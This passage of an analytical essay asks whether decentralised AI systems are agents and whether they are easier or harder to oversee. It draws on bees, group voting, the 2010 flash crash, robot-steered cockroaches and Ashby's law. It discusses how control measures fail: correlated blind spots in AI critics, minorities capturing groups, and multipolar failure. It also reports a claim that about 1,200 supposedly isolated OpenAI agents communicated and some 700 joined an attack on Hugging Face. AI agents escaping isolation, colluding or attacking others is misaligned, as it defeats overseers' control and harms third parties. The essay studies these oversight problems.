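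Honeybees show how a group can suppress conflict. A worker bee can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Biologists measure the genetic interests of relatives by relatedness, which is 1/2 between a worker and her own son and 1/4 between a worker and her brother, the queen's son. If the queen has mated equally with $n$ males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

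$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4n}$$

If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.15, less than her relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's son. Each worker would therefore gain by preventing the others from laying eggs, as well as by laying her own. Workers do eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, and nearly all the males in a hive are sons of the queen. If the queen had mated only once, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son would be 0.375, and workers would have no genetic reason of this kind to favour the queen's sons over one another's.

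If AI systems followed the same path, groups of them could become individuals with interests of their own. But a major transition removes conflict and can still leave control as widely spread as before. The bees became a group with a shared interest without acquiring a leader, since each worker polices the eggs she comes across.

Many lineages also never centralised. Jellyfish have lived for more than 500 million years with nerves spread through their bodies and no brain. Starfish have no brain either, although they are more closely related to us than insects are. An octopus has a large brain, but about two-thirds of its neurons are in its arms. Plants have no neurons and make up about four-fifths of the world's living matter, measured by carbon.

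These examples suggest that a centre is most useful to an animal that has to steer one body quickly. A software system that works on thousands of separate jobs has no such body. It also doesn't reproduce as worker bees do, so the conflicts that shaped the hive may never arise. Other conflicts could arise, for example between AI agents with different instructions. Similarly, Solé and colleagues think close partnerships between people and AI won't form stable larger individuals unless something aligns the partners' incentives and keeps conflict down.

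### A conclusion that no member accepts

People can unite a group much faster than evolution can, by giving it rules for making decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group with suitable rules can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that its members do not hold.

Suppose three inspectors have to decide whether to close a bridge. They agree to close it if and only if it has a deep crack, the crack is growing, and heavy traffic is on the way.

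| | Deep crack? | Growing? | Heavy traffic? | Close the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second inspector | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third inspector | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each inspector's views are consistent, but the majority's views contradict each other. The group accepts all three reasons for closing the bridge but unanimously refuses to close it. It can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the three reasons and drawing the conclusion from them, but then it will close the bridge even though no inspector thinks it should.

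In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally, and treats all propositions alike. To guarantee consistency, a group has to give up at least one of these conditions. In practice, its view on a question will sometimes differ from that of most of its members.

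A sceptic can answer that the inspectors' "belief" is only the output of a counting rule. List and Pettit reply, reasonably, that treating the group as an agent helps people predict what it will do. A lorry driver who knew only the inspectors' private opinions would expect the bridge to stay open, but one who knew the group's judgments and its procedure would plan another route.

However, the argument covers fewer distributed systems than it may seem to. A market has no procedure for detecting contradictions in the views its prices imply. A swarm of bees chooses a nest site, but there is no sign that it holds several linked beliefs that could conflict. Groups of language models are better candidates, because they can vote on linked propositions, as the inspectors do. If engineers added a step that checked the group's answers for contradictions and made the group stand by them later, they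 would supply much of what List and Pettit require. The group would not need a leader for this, since every member could see all the votes and apply the same check.

### Would the system's actions change its fate?

With so many routes to agency, it would help to have a test for whether a system had taken one. Solé and colleagues propose a formula based on survival. Let $V$ measure how far a system is from breaking down, for example through starvation. $V$ depends on the state of the system, $x$, and the state of its environment, $E$. If the system chooses its actions by a policy $\pi$, its expected total viability over a period $T$ is

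$$J(\pi) = \text{average of } \int_0^T V\,dt \ \text{ under policy } \pi$$

and its agency is

$$\mathscr{A} = \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\right|$$

This means that agency is high if a change in the system's policy would greatly change its prospects of survival.

An ant colony that stopped foraging would starve, so it should score well. A language model should score close to zero, because its file stays on the disk whether it answers well or badly. However, a company may withdraw a model that performs poorly. Whether the model's answers then affect its survival depends on whether an unused file counts as a surviving model.

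A more basic problem with the formula is that it measures a slope, and the slope of a smooth curve is zero at its peak. Suppose a colony's total viability is $100x(1-x)$, where $x$ is now the share of its workers that forage. Viability is highest, at 25, when half the workers forage. The slope is $100(1-2x)$, so a colony that sends out only a tenth of its workers has an agency of 80, while one that sends out the optimal half has an agency of 0. Solé and colleagues presumably don't intend this, since they explain agency as how much a system's choices matter for its continued existence. Comparing a good policy with a bad one would capture that better. Here the difference in viability between sending out half the workers and sending out none is 25, whatever the colony's current policy.

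Even a corrected version would measure only survival, so an AI system that worked for days towards a result and got around every obstacle would barely count as an agent.

### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, without reference to survival, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit does qualify, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

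In the paper's main example, a mouse can go left or right to one of two squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30 per cent.

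The researchers can change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse starts going left, its rule for deciding depends on where the cheese is. They can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If it then aims left to end up on the right, its rule also depends on what its movements do. Kenton and colleagues use such experiments to draw a diagram of which rules depend on which. They then give a procedure for identifying which variables in the diagram are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

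Whether a system counts as an agent by this definition depends on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Likewise, a program trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting when training ends, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program.

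The question also has two answers for an ant colony, depending on what we count as its policy. If experimenters remove the food at the end of a trail, ants stop marking it and the colony forages elsewhere. The colony therefore adapts if we treat its trails as part of its policy. But if its policy is the set of rules that the ants follow, only natural selection can change it, over generations. Natural selection then has the same role as the thermostat's designers.

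A language model can adapt to what it reads, even though its weights are usually fixed once training ends. If a user mentions that a command now archives files instead of deleting them, a good model will use the command more freely. The model therefore passes the test for agency when it can learn about a change from its text, but fails when it would need retraining to take the change into account.

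The two tests nearly disagree. Solé and colleagues' formula, read as they intend it, favours the colony over the language model, whereas a model that can use tools and see the results does well on Kenton and colleagues' causal test. The causal test is more useful for deciding whether a distributed system has become an agent, because it can be run on the group's joint output without finding a controller or a written goal. However, it requires knowing how to measure and change every variable in the diagram, which is easy for a mouse in a box or a simulated group of AI agents but very hard for a market.

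### Are more capable models more coherent?

If greater capability made systems more like agents with stable goals, one might expect their mistakes to become more consistent too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving language models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30. They split the models' errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

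Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that is right six times in ten averages 0.6. Its squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Its incoherence is the variance's share of the total error of 0.4, which is 60 per cent. A model that is right only once in ten has a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, so its incoherence is 10 per cent.

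Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave. On all these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long attempts were also clearly more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the pattern can't be due only to harder questions taking longer.

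Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy.

The second finding is less surprising than it sounds. In the example of right and wrong answers, a model's incoherence on a single question equals its success rate, so a model that starts to get a hard question right some of the time will automatically look more incoherent. The researchers measured error differently for the Qwen3 comparison, but a similar effect may have contributed. This effect can't easily explain the finding about long reasoning, because accuracy there was about the same or lower.

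Incoherence is also only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the variance itself falls. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.04 while incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, variance falls from 0.20 to 0.03. The model then does what its users want much more reliably, although a larger share of its remaining error is random.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks did better, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The networks seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. The researchers argue that very few of the ways a complicated system can behave amount to pursuing a fixed goal, so nobody should expect a model to do so without a lot of training.

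Their results also suggest that a group can be more coherent than its members. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. For the example model that is right six times in ten, averaging four attempts reduces the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and the incoherence from 60 to 27 per cent. Ant colonies chose nests more consistently than single ants did, perhaps partly for a similar reason. But averaging works only if the system can make several attempts before it commits itself, so it can't help once an agent has, for example, sent an email.

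Hägele and colleagues measured coherence against known right answers. They did not look for hidden goals in the models, and they warn that consistent errors could come to dominate if developers trained a capable model on the wrong objective. The models they tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

Coherent preferences don't imply coherent errors. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently, with fewer cycles. A model could thus be hard to drain of money through a series of trades and still fail unpredictably on a long task. Because the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, their choices alone don't show whether their preferences were complete. Researchers could test this as Thornley does with the egg and the album, by adding a small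 bonus to one of two closely matched outcomes and checking whether it settles the choice.

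## Is a system without a centre easier or harder to control?

Many fears about advanced AI concern a single system that pursues a goal its overseers don't share and hides this from them. A system with no centre and no goal of its own seems unlikely to do that, which is a reason to expect it to be easier to control. But overseers also need to predict roughly what a system will do, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it if necessary. Each of these tasks can be harder if no part is in charge.

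### Services that check each other

Drexler thought his market of limited AI services was a safer design as well as a practical one. People could test each service, compare it with its rivals, and replace it if it did badly. He also thought people could get good advice from services they didn't trust. One service might design a bridge while others, built differently and with no memory of earlier jobs, looked for faults. The services could mislead the engineers only if they all hid the same fault. They would have no chance to agree to do this, and each could earn a reward by reporting the fault.

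The strength of this argument depends on how different the services are. If each of three critics misses a fault 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they learned from the same data and have the same blind spot, they may all miss it 20 per cent of the time. Since most groups of AI agents are made of near-identical models, the true figure may often be closer to 20 per cent.

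The services also have to stay separate, and they may not. According to METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages in July 2026, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

### Governing roles instead of minds

Evans and colleagues expect AI to grow into a society of many agents, and want to govern it as people govern societies. Developers now align a model mainly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this method can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which rules and roles keep agents in check whatever each agent is like inside. For example, a courtroom gives the judge, lawyers and jurors known duties, so it can function whoever fills those roles.

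They also want institutions to use AI to check each other. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine the risk assessments of another branch of government. Without such systems, they warn, a financial regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to detect collusion between trading programs that no person could follow.

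An overseer who uses this approach only has to know whether an agent has done its job, not what it wants. This helps when the agents are hard to interpret. But human courts rely on penalties as well as job descriptions. A judge who takes bribes can lose her career and go to prison, while it is unclear what would deter an AI judge that can be copied or deleted. Evans and colleagues draw an analogy with human institutions but don't test whether it holds for AI.

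Rules for each role also can't prevent every harm, because a group can go wrong while all its members do their jobs.

### Kelly's list

The writer Kevin Kelly described this difficulty in *Out of Control* (1994), which compares "swarm" systems, such as beehives and economies, with clockwork. He lists five benefits of swarms: they adapt to new conditions, evolve, survive the loss of parts, build on their own growth and produce novelty. He also lists five drawbacks:

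- They waste resources, because many parts duplicate each other's work.
- Nobody has full control of them.
- Their behaviour is hard to predict.
- Their causes are hard to trace, because every part affects many others, which affect it in turn.
- Complex ones take a long time to start up, since each layer has to settle down.

Some of the benefits of a system without a centre are also drawbacks for an overseer. If the system can survive the loss of any part, the overseer can't fix it by removing one. An ant colony keeps foraging after a bird eats a hundred of its workers, and for the same reason a householder can't get rid of the colony by killing the ants in the kitchen.

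Kelly thought people could still guide a swarm by using its own tendencies, as a shepherd does with a flock. Sheep run from wolves, so a dog can move them. He advised using clockwork systems where control matters most, swarms where adaptability matters most, and a mixture for most other jobs. He expected people to give up some of robots' adaptability to keep them under control.

He was less helpful on responsibility. He wrote that "whether we understand a system or not, we are responsible for it", but did not explain who "we" are. If one company owns every part of a distributed system, the law can hold that company responsible. Assigning responsibility is much harder when the parts have hundreds of owners, as in a financial market.

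### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, reconstructs the events.

Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.

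High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They didn't want to keep them, so they soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume of trading, and the fund's program sold faster as a result (CNNMoney, 2010). If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 2,700 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would aim to sell 5,400, although no new buyer had appeared.

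Other firms bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2.45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers were then offering to take fewer than 1,050 more, less than 1 per cent of what they had offered to take at the start of the day. The Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, and the market briefly lost about $1 trillion in value.

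At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for a while, because there were few buyers and the drop had triggered customers' standing orders to sell. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40. By 3.08, the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

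The crash didn't depend on anyone wanting it. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trades of every account in the E-mini market that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash in much the same way as before it. These firms and the slower market makers, who also bought and sold throughout the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 version of the paper that the high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it.

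An inspector who tested each program separately might therefore have found nothing wrong. The fund's program sold more when trading was busy, which is usually when a large sale disturbs the price least, and the fast traders prudently limited how much they held. The problem came from how the programs interacted, so Drexler's safeguards would have exposed it only if somebody had tested the programs together under stress.

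The crash also illustrates the problem of responsibility. Regulators never charged the fund with an offence. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. They said this had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to market manipulation the following year. Even if the authorities were right about his contribution, his orders were one of several causes.

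But Kelly was too pessimistic in some ways. Investigators could work out much of what had happened because the exchange had recorded every trade and the account behind it. The five-second pause also worked even though nobody understood the cause at the time. In June 2010, regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares. The market still had no one in charge of prices, but it had become somewhat easier to control.

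### Competing firms without a brake

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a slower and much worse failure in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies adopt software that recommends profitable decisions. Those that let it act without waiting for a manager grow faster, so automation spreads to whole firms. These firms trade increasingly with each other, in mining, manufacturing and transport, until no one can follow what they do. Directors and regulators see rising profits but can't tell whether people are benefiting. Eventually, the firms use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

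No firm in the story aims to hurt anyone. If one slows down, a competitor takes its business, so correcting a single firm changes very little. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it continues regardless of which agents carry it out.

A sceptic can object that people own these firms. If each system served its owners well, it would warn them that their water was running out, and they would tell it to stop. The story therefore seems possible only if each system fails its owners, which is the usual alignment problem.

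But good advice isn't always enough. For example, ten firms might fish the same lake, where an extra boat earns its owner 10 and costs every firm, including the owner, 2 in lost fish. Each firm gains 8 by adding a boat, whatever the others do, but if all ten add one, each earns 10 and loses 20. An honest adviser would warn every owner of this, but would still have to admit that each owner would make more money by adding a boat. The owners need a rule that binds them all, such as a limit on boats.

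Critch's story is a possibility, not a forecast based on data. The 2010 crash supports part of it by showing that automated firms can cause a large harm that none of them seeks. However, the crash was over within the hour, partly because the exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini at once, and nobody can stop a whole economy that way.

### Four robots among twelve cockroaches

An overseer who can't command a group may still be able to join it. Halloy, Sempo, Deneubourg and their colleagues tried this with cockroaches and described the results in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (2007).

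They put 16 cockroaches in a round arena a metre wide for three hours. It had two shelters made of plastic discs, each large enough for the whole group. Cockroaches wander at random, rest under any shelter they find, and stay longer if it is dark or crowded. A simplified form of the rule for how often each one leaves is

$$Q = \frac{\theta}{1 + \rho\,(x/S)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the highest rate of leaving, which is lower for a darker shelter. $x$ is the number of animals in the shelter, $S$ is the number it can hold, and $\rho$ and $n$ set the effect of company. Take $\rho = 100$, $n = 2$ and $S = 40$ as an illustration. Four occupants halve the rate of leaving, while 16 reduce it to a seventeenth. A shelter that gets ahead by chance therefore tends to keep its occupants and gain more, and the group usually ends up together although none of its members has compared the shelters.

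The researchers then replaced four of the 16 cockroaches with small wheeled robots. They wrapped the robots in cockroach-scented paper and programmed them with the same kind of rule, so the insects treated them as members of the group. When the shelters were equally dark, the mixed groups made a clear choice in 28 of 30 trials, much as all-cockroach groups did.

In the next experiment, one shelter was lighter than the other, and the researchers programmed the robots to prefer it.

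| Group | Chose the darker shelter | Chose the lighter shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cockroaches | 73% | 27% |
| 12 cockroaches and 4 robots | 39% | 61% |

The figures for cockroaches without robots cover only the 22 of 30 trials in which the cockroaches chose a shelter. The robots made up a quarter of the mixed group and more than doubled the share of choices for the lighter shelter. They couldn't fully control the result because they also responded to the presence of others, and in 39 per cent of trials they followed the cockroaches to the darker shelter.

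This is close to Kelly's idea of shepherding. The researchers changed what the group did without giving orders or altering any of the cockroaches. Solé and colleagues report that a few robotic fish can steer a school in a similar way. An overseer could correct a distributed system in this way, by adding some well-behaved members.

But anyone else could do the same. The cockroaches accepted the robots because the robots smelled right, and could not tell who had programmed them. A minority can also sway a group without any outsider. In *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021) mixed insects that preferred a scented shelter with others that they had trained to have no preference. The more insects there were that preferred the scented shelter, the more often the group chose it.

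A minority can probably capture a group more easily when the group's members check less for themselves. The cockroaches had only a mild reason to resist, since the light under the two shelters differed by about a quarter, and they might not have followed the robots somewhere dangerous. A honeybee scout inspects a nest site before she dances for it, so a few false dancers would find it harder to lead a swarm to a bad site. But members that check everything are also harder for a legitimate overseer to steer. A designer who wants only the overseer to be able to steer the group needs to give the overseer a signal that members can recognise and others can't imitate.

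### How many responses does an overseer need?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a general limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety compares the number of different disturbances a system can face with the number of different responses its controller can make. In its simplest form,

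$$O \geq \frac{D}{R}$$

where $D$ is the number of disturbances, $R$ is the number of responses, and $O$ is the smallest number of different outcomes that the controller can hold the system to. The formula assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose a system has ten modules, each either working or faulty, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. An overseer with eight responses can't reduce the results to fewer than 1,024 / 8 = 128 outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, she would need 1,024 responses, and an eleventh module would double that number. The regulators with spreadsheets that Evans and colleagues describe have this problem, and the AI auditors Evans and colleagues propose would give the regulators more responses.

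The law counts possible disturbances and responses, so having more parts doesn't necessarily make a distributed system harder to control. A single large neural network can behave in far more ways than ten simple modules. Spreading control out can even help. Ten local overseers with two responses each have 1,024 combined responses, enough for all ten modules if the modules don't affect one another. If they do affect one another, as the trading programs did, each overseer may see nothing unusual in its own module.

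An overseer can also reduce the number of cases she has to handle separately. She may not care which of a thousand harmless outcomes occurs, so she only needs enough responses to avoid the harmful ones. Some responses also have the same result whatever went wrong. When the Chicago exchange stopped trading, that one response was enough for any pattern of orders, because no pattern could produce a trade. This works only where stopping is safe, and an air traffic control system can't stop while planes are in the air.

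A system can partly control itself. Solé and colleagues describe Ashby's homeostat, a machine that changed its internal arrangement at random whenever it left its safe range. Someone had to define that range, but the machine could find the right arrangement without outside help.

### Good behaviour, almost always

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that nobody will ever have complete control of a general intelligence. He adapts bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge settle for good enough decisions. An AI has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is all people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

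He argues that a robot waiter or care assistant needs to act without constant instructions, revise its plans, invent solutions and keep learning, but that these abilities would also let it deceive or disobey. Because the robot is a complex adaptive system in a complex world, nobody can foresee every situation it will meet or what it will do there, and its values may change as it learns.

Minai builds part of this conclusion into his definitions. He defines general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its environment on its own behalf, so an obedient machine without drives of its own wouldn't count, however many problems it could solve. The part of his argument about self-interest wouldn't apply to a system that wasn't an agent, but the part about complexity still would, because interacting programs can behave in ways their makers didn't expect even if none of the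 programs has drives of its own.

"Almost always" can still mean many failures. If a network of agents takes a million actions a day and 99.99 per cent are acceptable, 100 a day are not. Whether this is tolerable depends on how bad those 100 are and whether their effects can spread, as the fall in the E-mini did.

Minai recommends teaching AI agents values in stages, as children learn them, and building agents more like animals, so that people can understand their motives. This counts against colony-like designs, because people are better at guessing what a dog wants than what a market will do. However, he expects millions or billions of independent agents, and thinks trying to install kill switches in them would be futile. Even if people understood each agent, they would still have to predict what the agents would do together.

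### Watching for machines that feed themselves

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, would watch for machines that take energy from their surroundings and use it to maintain and copy themselves, whatever their motives or intelligence. A bacterium does this, and it can kill without thinking. Like Jaeger, Hossaini thinks real agency comes from the work of staying alive. He worries that engineers could create such machines, by accident or on purpose, well before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that the machines might spread like an invasive species.

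He therefore proposes engineering standards that stop AI systems from gathering energy directly from their environment. He also wants energy audits of digital networks, a search of the internet for unexplained flows of energy and information, and plans for containing an outbreak, modelled on those for epidemics. He admits that nobody knows whether self-maintaining programs could evolve on the internet, but thinks looking for them would take few resources.

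Energy use is much easier to measure than a goal, and an auditor can measure it without finding a controller or deciding where a system ends. This makes the proposal unusually well suited to systems without a centre. But it addresses only one danger. It would not have covered the programs in the 2010 crash, which ran on electricity their owners had paid for, and Critch's firms could also buy theirs. A ban on gathering energy would also affect harmless devices, such as a solar-powered weather station that uses AI to decide when to take readings. It would make more sense to apply the strictest rules to machines that can both power and copy themselves.
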